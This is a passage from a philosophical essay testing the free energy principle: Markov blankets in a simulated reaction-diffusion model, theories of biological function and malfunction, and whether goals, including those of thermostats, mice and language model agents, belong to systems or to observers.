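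Correlation detects only roughly linear relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information. This measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent.

| Known about the boundary | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 |
| Concentration of both chemicals | 0.061 |

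Knowing the flux *increased* the dependence between the inside and outside by about 73%. The dependence increased in all 20 random samples that Pearson drew from the data.

This is because flux is a collider, a common effect of two causes. Diffusion across a boundary depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides. Suppose we roll two dice. The results are independent, but if we learn that the first is three higher than the second and then see that the first is a five, we know the second is a two. Knowing the difference connects the two numbers, just as fever and hot weather became connected in the earlier example.

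Concentration at the boundary is a more natural blanket than flux because it is a state of the system rather than a difference between states, so a defender of the principle could fairly have rejected flux from the start. But concentration removed only about a fifth of the dependence, so choosing flux doesn't fully explain the failure. Pearson kept flux as the official blanket to avoid trying variables until one worked, which would have been a form of the Markov blanket trick.

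Neither crowding nor spot size explained the dependence, and it remained when Pearson compared each spot only with itself at other times. The remaining correlation shrank to −0.07 when Pearson used a different outlining method to include touching spots. But knowing the flux still increased the mutual information, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats, so the main result doesn't depend on how the spots are outlined.

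### A thicker boundary

Pearson then asked how much of a spot's surroundings we would need to know before its inside became independent of whatever lay beyond. This test extended the blanket with a band around each spot and measured the dependence between the spot and a ring outside the band. For comparison, Pearson did the same with disks of the spots' size, about 21 pixels in radius, in places without a spot.

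| Width of band (pixels) | Dependence for empty disks (nats) | Dependence for spots (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No band, only flux | 0.217 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.092 |
| 16 | −0.008 | 0.032 |
| 24 | −0.006 | 0.000 |

Mutual information can't be negative, so the values below zero are estimation errors. A band slightly wider than the spot's radius screens the spot almost completely. This result partly supports Friston's expectation that short-range interactions produce blankets, and it also fits the weak-blanket proposal.

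But the empty disks also have blankets, and thinner ones. In a chemical field where everything spreads gradually, nearby concentrations contain most of the information about those further away. If having a blanket makes something a distinct thing, then an empty patch is as distinct as a spot that feeds, grows and divides. The band around a spot is also an odd boundary, because its area is more than three times the spot's. The only finding specific to spots is that their dependence on the outside extends about 8 pixels further than that of the empty disks.

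### A free energy curve without inference

Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, with the external state as the hidden cause and the fluxes as the observations. The belief was a Gaussian distribution whose mean was the best linear prediction of the external state from the internal one. On average over 689 divisions, free energy rose as a spot approached division, dropped when it divided, and rose again in the daughter spots.

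Pearson measured how far each spot's activator profile departed from the average profile of all spots. This quantity is much simpler than free energy and involves no beliefs or hidden causes, but it follows nearly the same curve. Averaged over the divisions, its correlation with free energy was 0.93.

Free energy is surprisal plus a divergence. The divergence was typically only about 0.01 nats, so the curve was almost entirely the surprisal of the flux, which measures how unusual a spot's exchange of chemicals was compared with that of other spots. The inward flux of substrate closely tracks how fast the spot consumes it. Free energy therefore changes over a spot's life because its chemistry changes as it grows.

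The equations governing the chemicals don't include the internal state, the external state or the flux. Pearson defined all three afterwards. Anyone can calculate a free energy from these quantities whether or not the spots infer anything, and with a flexible enough model the result will probably look sensible. It would be evidence of inference only if we had reason to expect a different curve from spots that didn't infer.

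### The limits of the spot test

Pearson reduced the inside and outside of each spot to one number each. This shouldn't have produced the dependence, because averaging can hide a connection between two regions but can't create one. Reducing the boundary to two numbers is a more serious limitation, because the full pattern of concentrations around the edge might screen the inside from the outside better than their averages do.

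The simulation also had no random fluctuations while it ran, whereas the principle's derivation assumes random fluctuations and a steady-state density. The simulation's spots look random because the chemistry is chaotic. Pearson found signs that the system stays in a stable statistical regime, but couldn't prove that the samples represent the density the theory requires.

The test also looked at single moments. A defender could say that a blanket should consist of the boundary's whole history, as in the path-based version. This would solve the memory problem, since a person's past sensory states include the sight of the table. But in the Gray–Scott model, any fixed region would pass such a test automatically, even an empty disk. The region's initial state and the concentrations at every point on its edge ever since determine everything inside it under the model's equations, so learning about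 the outside adds nothing. This kind of blanket therefore can't be used to identify where one thing ends and another begins.

### What a decisive test would need

Friston and colleagues tie falsifiability to a specific class of phenomena, so a test has to begin by naming the class. For example, a defender might claim that living bacteria have blankets at single moments, made up of certain measurable states of the membrane. Researchers would have to fix the list of states before they saw the results. Otherwise, whenever a boundary failed to screen off the inside from the outside, someone could add more states to it.

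The defender would also have to say how much dependence can remain between internal and external states, given the blanket, before the condition fails. Exact independence is too strict, because almost any real system would detectably violate it with enough observations. The inferential reading could set the limit. For instance, the blanket would separate the states too poorly to support that reading if knowing the internal state as well as the blanket changed our best estimate of the external state by more than the encoded belief's own margin of error.

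The empty disks are a good model for a control. A membrane should screen the inside of a cell better than an arbitrary surface of the same size and thickness in the surrounding fluid. If both screen equally well, we learn nothing about the cell from the fact that it has a blanket.

The version based on states requires the inside and outside to be conditionally independent given the boundary. Holding the boundary fixed, changing the outside and checking that the inside stays the same tests only for direct influence. Biehl and colleagues' four-state system would pass this test, because its outside affects its inside only through the blanket, but a correlation of 0.15 remains. Testing for conditional independence requires measuring the inside, the outside and the boundary together many times, which is difficult because estimates of mutual information become much less reliable as the number of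 variables grows.

Even a clear success would show only that the cell has a Markov blanket. To support the inferential reading, researchers would also have to look separately for a synchronisation map. They would then need a generative model, chosen in advance, that correctly predicts something a model without beliefs gets wrong, such as how the cell recovers from a disturbance it has never met before. Pearson's free energy curve would not have passed this test, because a comparison with the average spot did nearly as well.

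If a defender falls back on the version based on paths, the lack of direct influence between internal and external states will often guarantee the blanket, so measuring it will reveal little. Any empirical test then depends entirely on the generative model.

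## What makes an activity the function of a part

A Markov blanket belongs to a whole, such as a cell or a body, rather than to the parts that have functions. So even if a body met every condition of the free energy principle, we would still have to explain what makes pumping the function of its heart.

A theory of function has to distinguish functions, such as the heart's pumping, from side effects, such as its thumping, and allow for malfunction. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, argues that something has a function only if it could malfunction, because otherwise the word "function" would add nothing to a description of what happens. A planet whose orbit becomes unstable has not malfunctioned. A space agency using the orbit to guide a spacecraft might call the change a failure, but that standard comes from the agency.

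### Selected effects and causal roles

On the selected-effects account, a part's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why such parts still exist. *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle* (Mann and Pain, 2022) sets out Ruth Millikan's detailed 1984 version clause by clause. Roughly, an effect is a part's "proper function" if the part descends by copying from earlier parts that had that effect, and if it exists partly because parts with its structure tended to have that effect while other things didn't. Today's hearts exist partly because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. Those hearts also thumped, but the thumping doesn't explain why hearts still exist.

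The account explains malfunction well. Something counts as a heart because of its ancestry, so a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Karen Neander, another defender, held that a part malfunctions when it can't do what selection favoured it for. Selection doesn't have to act on genes. In Mann and Pain's example, a trained rat presses a lever because earlier presses brought food, so the habit has a proper function that began only with the rat's training.

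The main difficulty with this view is that it makes functions depend entirely on the past. Philosophers illustrate this with Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being created by a bolt of lightning in a swamp. His heart keeps him alive just as ours do, but on this view it has no function because it has no ancestors. A more realistic example is a new mutation, which would have no function in the first animal to carry it, even if it helped that animal.

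Robert Cummins's 1975 account leaves history out. To find a part's function, we choose a capacity of the whole system and work out what the part contributes to it. Physiologists do this when they explain circulation by what the heart, valves and vessels each do, and Swampman's heart has the same causal role as anyone else's. But because we choose the capacity, thumping becomes a function of the heart if we study how bodies reveal their illnesses to doctors with stethoscopes. Malfunction is also hard to explain, because a heart that has stopped contributes nothing to circulation. We can say it doesn't do what other hearts do, but analysing capacities doesn't explain why it should.

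### Function as contribution to characteristic states

The free energy principle suggests a way to choose the capacity without relying on history or on our interests. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, retell Friston and Klaas Stephan's example of snowflakes with wings. Ordinary snowflakes drift until they melt, but winged ones fly where the air is cold enough to keep them frozen. Nobody designed the wings and the snowflakes have no ancestors, yet it seems natural to say that the wings are for staying frozen.

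In general, a part's function would be its contribution to keeping the whole in the states characteristic of it. To make this precise, let p be the probability distribution over the whole's characteristic states, and let p′ be the distribution that would result if the part stopped a certain activity. The activity's contribution is then

(average of −ln p under p′) − (average of −ln p under p)

and the activity is a function if this number is positive. For example, suppose a person's blood flow at rest averages 5 litres a minute, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If her heart weakened, it would average 3 litres with the same spread. For two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means divided by twice the variance, which here is 4/0.5, or 8 nats. That is how much the stronger pumping contributes. Both averages have to use the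 same p. If we measured the weakened body against its own new distribution, its average surprisal would be no higher than before, and the stronger pumping would seem to have contributed nothing.

Nobody seems to have defended this account in full. Some defenders of the principle say that the brain minimises free energy just as the heart pumps blood, but this comparison assigns the whole task to the brain and doesn't explain what the heart is for. Mann and Pain come closest, arguing that "minimizing free energy gets you proper functions", though they attribute the functions to the whole system or its boundary, not to its organs.

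Mann and Pain apply Millikan's definition to systems that keep returning to the same set of states, such as a bacterium. They treat the bacterium at different moments as different individuals, and when it returns to an earlier state, they count the later one as a copy of the earlier one. A drop of ink in the same water would have dispersed, but the bacterium's effects on its surroundings help explain why it is still there, so those effects are its proper function under Millikan's definition.

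The weak step is the claim that later states are copies of earlier ones. Millikan requires that if the original had been different, the copy would have been different too, as with a photocopy. The bead on a spring from the derivation shows why returning to a state isn't enough. Suppose the bead is at 0.5 now and was also at 0.5 ten units of time ago. If someone had moved it to 0.8 then, its present position would differ by less than 0.00002. So the present position isn't a copy of the earlier one. The two match by coincidence, and the bead stays in the same region because the spring hasn't changed.

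Mann and Pain accept a reviewer's complaint that they stretch Millikan's notion "almost to breaking point". They claim only that if things that merely persist can have functions because of their past effects, then systems that meet the principle's conditions have them. They also point out that Swampman has no free energy at first, because he has no past from which to calculate the probabilities. As he survives, he gradually acquires both a free energy and proper functions. So their version still requires some history, but much less than evolution provides.

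### How parts work

Colombo and Wright ask whether the principle explains how parts work. Many philosophers of biology are mechanists, who think that a good explanation shows how a mechanism's components produce the phenomenon. They regard an analysis like Cummins's as a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes an explanation once someone identifies the structures that do each job. The free energy principle isn't obviously even a sketch, because it mentions no anatomical structures.

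A defender can reply that the principle leads to more specific theories, such as predictive coding. Colombo and Wright answer on the mechanists' behalf that brains might use other algorithms, and that predictive coding between layers of neurons can't be how bladder cells or plants work. Where predictive coding explains something, mechanists would credit that theory and not the principle. Colombo and Wright suggest that the principle might instead be a constraint that mechanistic explanations must respect. For instance, an account of the heart's valves and muscle has to be consistent with blood flow staying near 5 litres a minute, but nobody could infer from the principle that hearts have valves.

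To calculate a part's contribution we need p′, which describes what would happen if the part stopped, and we can't derive p′ from p. A healthy heart makes a sound whenever it pumps, so p alone gives no reason to call pumping its function rather than making the sound. Physiologists have to know the mechanism before they can say that blood would flow just as well if the heart were silent.

Even p′ isn't enough, because a state can be very unusual for a human body and still be harmless. A thumping chest is characteristic of a human body. Suppose the sound of the heartbeat at the chest averages 30 decibels with a standard deviation of 1, and some harmless change would muffle it to 20. By the same formula, the thumping contributes 100/2, or 50 nats, so it would be a function, and a much more important one than pumping the extra 2 litres of blood a minute.

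A defender could count only the variables on which survival depends, which Ashby called essential variables. This gives the right answer about hearts. But we know that blood flow is essential because a body breaks down without it, and the organisational account already defines functions by that fact.

### Five cases

The table applies each account to five parts. In the last column, we count only essential variables and treat the thermostat, its heater and the room as one system.

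| Part | Selected effects | Causal role | Organisational account | Characteristic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy heart | Pumping | Pumping, or thumping if we study diagnosis | Pumping | Pumping |
| Failing heart | Malfunction | A smaller contribution | Malfunction, on a disputed definition | Malfunction, if healthy states are the norm |
| Tumour | No function in the patient | Depends on the capacity we study | No function in the patient | No function, unless it keeps the patient in a stable state |
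| Thermostat's sensor | Detecting temperature, if manufacturers' choices count as selection | Detecting temperature | No intrinsic function | Detecting temperature |
| Pendulum's rod | None, unless clockmakers chose it | Holding the weight at a fixed distance | No intrinsic function | Holding the weight at a fixed distance |

The cells in a tumour compete, and those that attract blood vessels may leave more descendants. A selected-effects theorist can therefore say that attracting blood vessels has a function for the tumour's cells but not for the patient. A benign tumour of the parathyroid gland is a harder case for the characteristic-states account. Such a tumour can keep the calcium in a patient's blood slightly too high for years. If high calcium has become characteristic of the patient, the account implies that the tumour is a working part whose function is to keep calcium high.

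The pendulum's rod counts as having a function for the same reason the heart does, because without that part the system would leave its usual states. Nave raises a similar objection about whole systems, that the principle applies to any stable inanimate system. Requiring the whole system to plan ahead would exclude the pendulum, but then a tree's roots would have no function either.

Supporters of the organisational account disagree about how to define malfunction. Saborido, Moreno and Mossio hold that a part malfunctions when it fails to make a change that a regulatory mechanism signals for. For example, a coronary artery malfunctions if it doesn't widen enough for the extra blood when the nervous system prepares the body to run. Barandiaran objects that, on this definition, an artery can't malfunction while the body is at rest, however narrow it gets, and the nervous system can't malfunction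 by failing to send the signal.

Barandiaran's alternative starts from the states in which an organism is still alive but will die unless something changes. For each state, one works out the smallest sustained change that would prevent death. A part functions properly if its effects go in the required direction fast enough. It is "subfunctional" if they go in that direction too slowly, and it malfunctions if they don't go in that direction at all. A heart that pumps too little blood to keep its owner alive would therefore be subfunctional.

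### A long, stable illness

Suppose a woman develops a heart condition at 30, and her blood flow falls from 5 litres a minute to 3 for the rest of her life. If her characteristic states are the ones she has most often been in, then her heart is malfunctioning when she is 40, because she has been healthy for three quarters of her life. After she turns 60, she has been ill for longer than she was well, so her heart no longer counts as malfunctioning, although it has not improved. A treatment that restored her flow to 5 litres would count as the malfunction, because it would raise her average surprisal by 8 nats, measured against the distribution for her illness.

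One could reply that the relevant states are those of her kind. Christopher Boorse proposed a similar statistical standard in 1977, under which a part is dysfunctional if it departs from what is typical for the same species, age and sex. This works for a single patient, but it would count a disease as normal if nearly everyone had it. The result also depends on the comparison group. Colombo and Wright point out that if the principle's probabilities are long-run frequencies, somebody has to define a reference class. A flow of 3 litres is typical among women with the same heart condition. We would reject that comparison because those women are ill, but we were supposed to use the probabilities to determine who is ill.

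A defender of the free energy principle could appeal to the salmon's lineage instead, as defenders do when they say that evolution supplies a bacterium's preferences. But the defender would have to count only the ancestors that survived and reproduced. A female salmon lays thousands of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of them, on average, become breeding adults. Most salmon therefore die young, so a part that helps a salmon survive keeps it out of the states most typical of its kind. The defender would also have to ask which effects of the ancestors' parts helped them survive and reproduce, because their hearts made noise as well as pumping blood.

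The account has now become a version of the selected-effects account. Friston may not object, since he and Stephan wrote that "selection explains how biological systems arise". But then Swampman's heart has no function after all, and we learn the function of hearts from evolutionary biology.

Ancestral states can also be the wrong standard. Colombo and Wright borrow an example from Gershman and Daw, who ask whether the first amphibian out of the water should have dived back in. Its limbs had carried it into states that none of its ancestors had occupied. A selected-effects theorist would say that walking on land was not yet a function of the limbs. The lineage version of the characteristic-states account seems worse, because on that version walking would count against the limbs even if it helped the animal.

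Barandiaran's standard avoids these problems because it depends on what the organism needs, not on what is common. By this standard, an illness that is slowly killing the patient is clearly a malfunction. But if the woman could live with her condition indefinitely, her body seems to be in what Barandiaran calls a viable region, where survival requires no further change, so it is less clear that her heart is malfunctioning. Of the four accounts in the table, only the selected-effects account plainly counts a stable, survivable illness as a malfunction however long it lasts.

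### Artefacts and their users

A thermostat raises a similar problem. If its sensor sticks and the room stays at 30 degrees for years, 30 degrees becomes the characteristic temperature. The owner still calls the thermostat broken because she wants the room at 20. What people want from an artefact seems to set the standard for whether it works, which the frequency of its states can't do.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* treats the surface of a product as a Markov blanket, which for a cup consists of the wall, the rim and the handle. An existing algorithm looks for the blanket that best fits measurements of an object, but the result doesn't tell a designer what the surface should do. The paper modifies the algorithm to include a designer's requirements, each with a target, a tolerance and a weight. Suppose the outside of a cup should be at 40 degrees, with a tolerance of 5 and a weight of 2. A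 model that predicts 52 degrees misses the target by 12, so its penalty is 2 × (12 − 5), or 14. The modified algorithm looks for a blanket that fits the data well and incurs small penalties.

Two sets of requirements can produce surfaces of the same type that do different jobs, and if the data are completely uninformative, the requirements alone determine the type. This is a sensible way to design things, but the function enters the calculation as a separate term, so finding the blanket does not reveal it.

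The paper then describes a product as a relation between the designer's model and the user's bodily expectations, and defines the best design as the one that minimises the divergence between them. This explains why a door is badly designed if people expect to pull its handle but have to push. The definition is less helpful when someone is happy to keep pens in a mug that the designer meant for coffee.

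In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) proposes that a thing's function is its contribution to an agent's goal. The mug's function is then to hold pens in its owner's work, whatever the designer intended. If nobody wanted the room warm any more, the thermostat's sensor would lose its function, although it would still keep the temperature steady. On the characteristic-states account, the sensor would keep its function, because it would still make the same contribution to the same states.

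Nahas also applies the idea to organisms, so that the heart's function depends on the goals of the animal it belongs to. Nahas argues that because artefacts get their functions from agents, we can't explain the purposes of organisms by comparing them to machines. This account gives hearts a standard without an outside user, but only if the animal really has goals. If the goals were only part of how we describe the animal, the heart's function would be no more intrinsic than the mug's.

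## Whether goals belong to the system or to its description

Suppose a quantity x drifts back towards 20 at a rate of −0.5(x − 20), so it returns faster the further away it is, while random jostling of strength 1 disturbs it. In the long run, x has a bell-shaped distribution around 20 with a variance of 2. The drift is exactly a descent on surprisal, as it was for the bead in the derivation. When x is 24, for example, the drift and the negative of the slope of surprisal are both −2.

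This x could be the temperature of a room in degrees, if a thermostat adjusts the heating in proportion to the error, or the position of a bead on a spring in millimetres. People readily say that the thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, but hardly anyone would say that the bead is trying to be at 20 millimetres. In both cases 20 is the most probable value according to the equation, and we can't tell from the equation whether it is a goal.

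Disturbing the two systems doesn't distinguish them. A draught that adds −1 to the drift moves the room's resting temperature to 18 degrees, and a steady push of the same size moves the bead's resting position to 18 millimetres. A better thermostat could keep track of its past errors and bring the room back to 20 degrees, but its equation would be more complicated, and we could ask the same question about that equation.

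### Pendulums and a steam engine

Kirchhoff and colleagues describe two pendulums hanging from a beam, which synchronise only if the beam is free to move. They treat the beam as a Markov blanket, each pendulum's position as its active state and its velocity as its sensory state. On this description, each pendulum is a generative model of the other. They say the pendulums must infer each other, because anyone who knew the state of one could infer the state of the other. But in that case the observer makes the inference, like a botanist who works out past rainfall from tree rings.

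Baltieri and colleagues work through a more detailed example, the Watt governor. They start with a generative model in which a hidden state of the engine produces the angle of the governor's arms and returns to a resting angle at a certain rate. They assume this rate is very high, so the governor's "belief" about the hidden state settles at the resting angle almost at once, whatever the arms are doing. Action can then reduce only one part of free energy, the squared difference between the actual angle and the resting angle. Once they set two constants to suitable values, the action that reduces this difference follows the equation engineers already used for the engine near its steady speed.

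This belief hardly changes with evidence. We can do the same for the room and the bead by fixing the belief at 20 and defining free energy as 0.25(x − 20)², which gives the original drift. Baltieri and colleagues call it a category mistake to look for the generative model inside the governor. They add that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can control something without representing it. The angle of the governor's arms correlates with engine speed, but he held that a mere correlation isn't a representation. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) disagrees with this use of the example and argues that the governor does compute. Even if that is right, computing isn't enough to give the governor a goal, since a pocket calculator computes without having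 one.

### The claim that there is no useful line

In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Friston and colleagues write that "we cannot construct a useful demarcation" between genuine cognition and dynamics that only look cognitive. They welcome this result. In their view, a principled line would require cognitive and non-cognitive systems to obey different laws, and so would require something like an *élan vital*, a special life-force.

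This doesn't follow. A sorted pack of cards and a shuffled one obey the same laws, yet there is a principled difference between them. Someone who thinks planners differ from stones can likewise hold that the difference lies only in how their parts are arranged.

Ramstead and colleagues also argue that, without "breaking the blanket itself", nobody can distinguish a system that actually infers from one that only looks as if it does. But biologists and engineers often do look inside. Ramstead and colleagues would reply that someone who opens up a brain still has to infer what is there from measurements. That is true, but we also have to infer how a thermostat is wired from measurements, and we can still find out.

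Ramstead and colleagues make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. They say the free energy principle doesn't help us work out where life or consciousness begins, since it also applies to stones. The room and the bead support this claim because the principle gives them the same description, though another method might still tell them apart.

### Goals as a matter of degree

Ramstead and colleagues suggest that cognition is a more advanced version of what simpler systems do. *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (2021) develops a similar view and describes it as supporting panpsychism. It argues that if any physical system has free choice, in the sense that past events don't fully determine its behaviour, then all of them do, and that systems differ only in how much choice they have. An electron's charge and mass never change, so they can't implement a choice. A rock's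 internal states can change, for example when it absorbs water, but not in ways that implement interesting choices "from our human perspective". Organisms spend energy on examining their surroundings in different ways, some much more than others.

The phrase "from our human perspective" is a problem for this view, because it makes the scale depend on what interests us. A scale needs a measure that people can apply without first agreeing on which choices are interesting.

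*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of goal-directedness. We start with a possible goal, written as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. For each average level of success, we find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. The system's score is how much better the best of these predicts its behaviour than random choice does. For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on the right. If the mouse always goes right, its score is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it goes right 80% of the time, its score is 0.19, and if it chooses at random, its score is 0.

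This is a useful measure of how well a goal fits some behaviour. But a thermostat that always switches the heater correctly gets the highest possible score for its one decision, just like the mouse that always goes right. The measure therefore doesn't capture what people usually mean when they say a mouse has goals in a fuller sense than a thermostat does.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that the score depends on how finely we describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals may predict the same turn to the right. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The example supports only the weaker conclusion that one maze isn't enough to tell the three goals apart. A mouse that ignores cheese after a large meal of grain probably wanted to stop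 being hungry.

### What would happen if actions had different effects

Another approach is to look at what a system would do in other circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

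The main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. These figures swap if the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, or if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three quarters of the time. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned about either change should start trying to go left. In the second case, it would be trying to go away from where the cheese usually is in order to reach it, which would be hard to explain without mentioning a goal.

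By this test, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, and conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

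This test explains rather well why we say the thermostat is trying to do something and the bead isn't, but it is awkward for biology. A bacterium that follows a fixed rule would fail the test on its own, but would probably pass if we included the natural selection that produced the rule. Natural selection would then be part of an agent, even though it has no goals according to those who think goals require temporal depth.

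The test also works only if the system finds out about the change. If someone secretly reverses a car's steering, the driver will crash at first, despite having goals. Kenton and colleagues deal with this by letting the mouse learn over repeated trials.

### The observer's choices

Dennett's approach to beliefs and desires begins with the person making the prediction. We can predict a thermostat from the physics of its parts, which is the physical stance. We can take the design stance and assume it will do what its makers intended. Or we can take the intentional stance and say that it wants the room at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder than that, and will therefore turn on the heat. On Dennett's view, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is a good way to predict it.

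*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes this to mean, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system has goals. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) distinguish the observer's choice of which states are good from the patterns in the system's behaviour that make an interpretation possible, which are real properties of the system. For example, one observer might count room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees as good and another might choose a different range, but whether the room stays between 19 and 25 degrees does not depend on either choice.

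In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and argue that an observer can't apply any of them without first choosing a reference frame.

| Condition | What the observer chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being an individual | Where the boundary lies | Is a stick part of the person using it? |
| Being the source of its actions | Which causal variables to consider | Does a wall act when a wrecking ball knocks it over? |
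| Having a goal | What counts as a meaningful goal | Is a rock trying to roll downhill? |
| Adapting | Which changes in behaviour count | Does a fixed rule adapt if it responds to its inputs? |

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system counts as an agent under their test can depend on which variables the causal model includes. For a thermostat, it depends on whether the model includes the designers.

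Abel and colleagues are right that we need a frame, but they go too far in calling the choice arbitrary. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the track, but once we choose, the facts determine the answer. Goals seem to be similar. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always gives the setting of 20 degrees, and we could say that giving this setting is its goal. If we say instead that its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, we can open a window and see that it does nothing about the cold. Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined frames mathematically or settled how to choose between them, though they suggest that predictive power might be one way.

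McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, make the problem of choosing more precise. They describe a system's supposed goals and beliefs as an imaginary environment that sometimes produces a success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of at least one success in that environment. They prove that for every deterministic system, there is an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. For example, we can imagine an environment where any deviation from that behaviour makes success impossible. On this interpretation, a deterministic thermostat believes that it must switch the heater exactly as it does or fail forever. They call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour.

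Sensible attributions of beliefs and goals can conflict even when they fit everything an agent does. In one example, an agent enters one of two environments and can't tell which. Nine times out of ten it has already succeeded and enters X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it hasn't succeeded and enters Y, where it needs action B to succeed. If it wants to succeed at least once, it should always choose B, because it has nothing left to gain in X. We could say that the agent is certain it is in Y, or that it thinks X is much more likely but doesn't care about succeeding twice.

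The free energy principle avoids this abundance of interpretations, but only because it ties a system's beliefs to its actual surroundings by definition. McGregor and colleagues allow all consistent interpretations and admit that they can't yet say which are better. They think limits on a system's memory and other resources may provide the answer. But a thermostat that feared permanent failure would need no more memory than an ordinary one, so such limits might not rule out every silly interpretation.

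### Changing what a system predicts

If behaviour fits too many interpretations, the natural next step is to examine the system's internal dynamics. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether these dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs about hidden states and taking the best action given those beliefs. This test is stricter than looking at behaviour alone. However, Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has, in a related sense, a model of its environment, and that model may be trivial.

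Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish *being* a model from *having* one. They think the Watt governor is only a model, from an observer's point of view, whereas brains may have models. The difference is one of degree, and we are justified in saying that a system has a model if this leads to new, testable predictions.

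Changing a system's target isn't enough to test whether the goal belongs to the system. Turning the thermostat's dial to 22 warms the room to 22 degrees, but moving the spring's anchor by 2 millimetres also moves the bead's resting place by 2 millimetres. A better test would change what the system predicts its actions will do.

Suppose we could do this to the animal in the stomach example, which prefers to be fed and predicts that policy A is more likely than policy B to get it fed. We could swap the two predictions, the two preferences, or both.

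| Preferences | Predictions | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.04 | 0.51 | A |
| Swapped | Original | 1.36 | 0.51 | B |
| Original | Swapped | 0.51 | 0.04 | B |
| Swapped | Swapped | 0.51 | 1.36 | A |

Either swap alone reverses the choice, and both together restore it. The bead and the thermostat can't pass this test because they have no predictions to swap. A device with two switches could reproduce the table, so experimenters would have to repeat the test with new actions and outcomes.

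Finding such variables is easier than showing that the system uses them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate a grid towards a goal square. From its internal activity, they could decode roughly where it and the goal were, as well as plans several moves long. But as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out, a system may not use the information we can decode from it. To show that it does, an experimenter has to change that information without damaging the rest and get the intended behaviour. The experimenter also has to show that random changes, or changes towards the wrong target, don't have the same effect.

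*ManipScope* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. The experimenters replaced a robot controller's internal representations of the future with those from a run with a different instruction, and kept everything else the same. The controller's actions changed, but the experiment didn't establish that they shifted usefully towards the other instruction's target. The change alone doesn't show that the controller had a new goal, because disrupting the controller could also change its actions.

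Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers will find goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the networks' weights couldn't tell which task each had learned. But this suggests only that the networks shared no code the classifier could learn, and each might still have had its own. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brains track their progress through a task, which suggests that a mouse need not represent its goal explicitly. Experimenters could still test whether altering this sense of progress makes the mouse behave as though it were nearer the end.

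If a system passed the double swap with many new actions, it would be hard to argue that its goals were only in the observer's description, because the observer would have chosen which variables to change but not how the system responded. This result would favour the causal answer. Having goals could still be a matter of degree, since some systems could pass with more actions or further into the future than others. For a system with no predictions to change, like the thermostat, whether to speak of a goal seems mainly a question of convenience.

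The observer would still have some choice about what to call the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If we swapped its predictions about yellow things, its behaviour would change, and it would probably run to a yellow block of wood. We could say that it wants yellow things, or that it wants cheese and has made a mistake. To justify calling it a mistake, we would have to point to how the mouse came to search for yellow things, because the experiment shows only what it is searching for now.

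## Whether artificial systems can have goals of their own

An engineer could build a robot that passes the double swap. It would predict the results of its actions and compare them with a list of preferences, and its choices would change in the right way if we altered either the predictions or the preferences. On the causal view, the robot would have a goal. But the engineer wrote the list, so we might say the goal is really the engineer's. Philosophers disagree about what more the robot would need to have a goal of its own. Having a goal is also separate from being conscious, since a robot might pursue a goal without feeling anything when it succeeds, and a person who is daydreaming is conscious without pursuing much.

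### Modelling, calculating and surviving

Three claims about a machine are easy to confuse: that we can model it as minimising free energy, that it calculates free energy and acts on the result, and that it lasts only because it keeps free energy low. One of these can be true when another is false. For example, a bacterium lasts only because it stays near its usual states, but probably nothing in it calculates free energy.

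| System | Can we model it as minimising free energy? | Does it calculate free energy? | Does it fall apart if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
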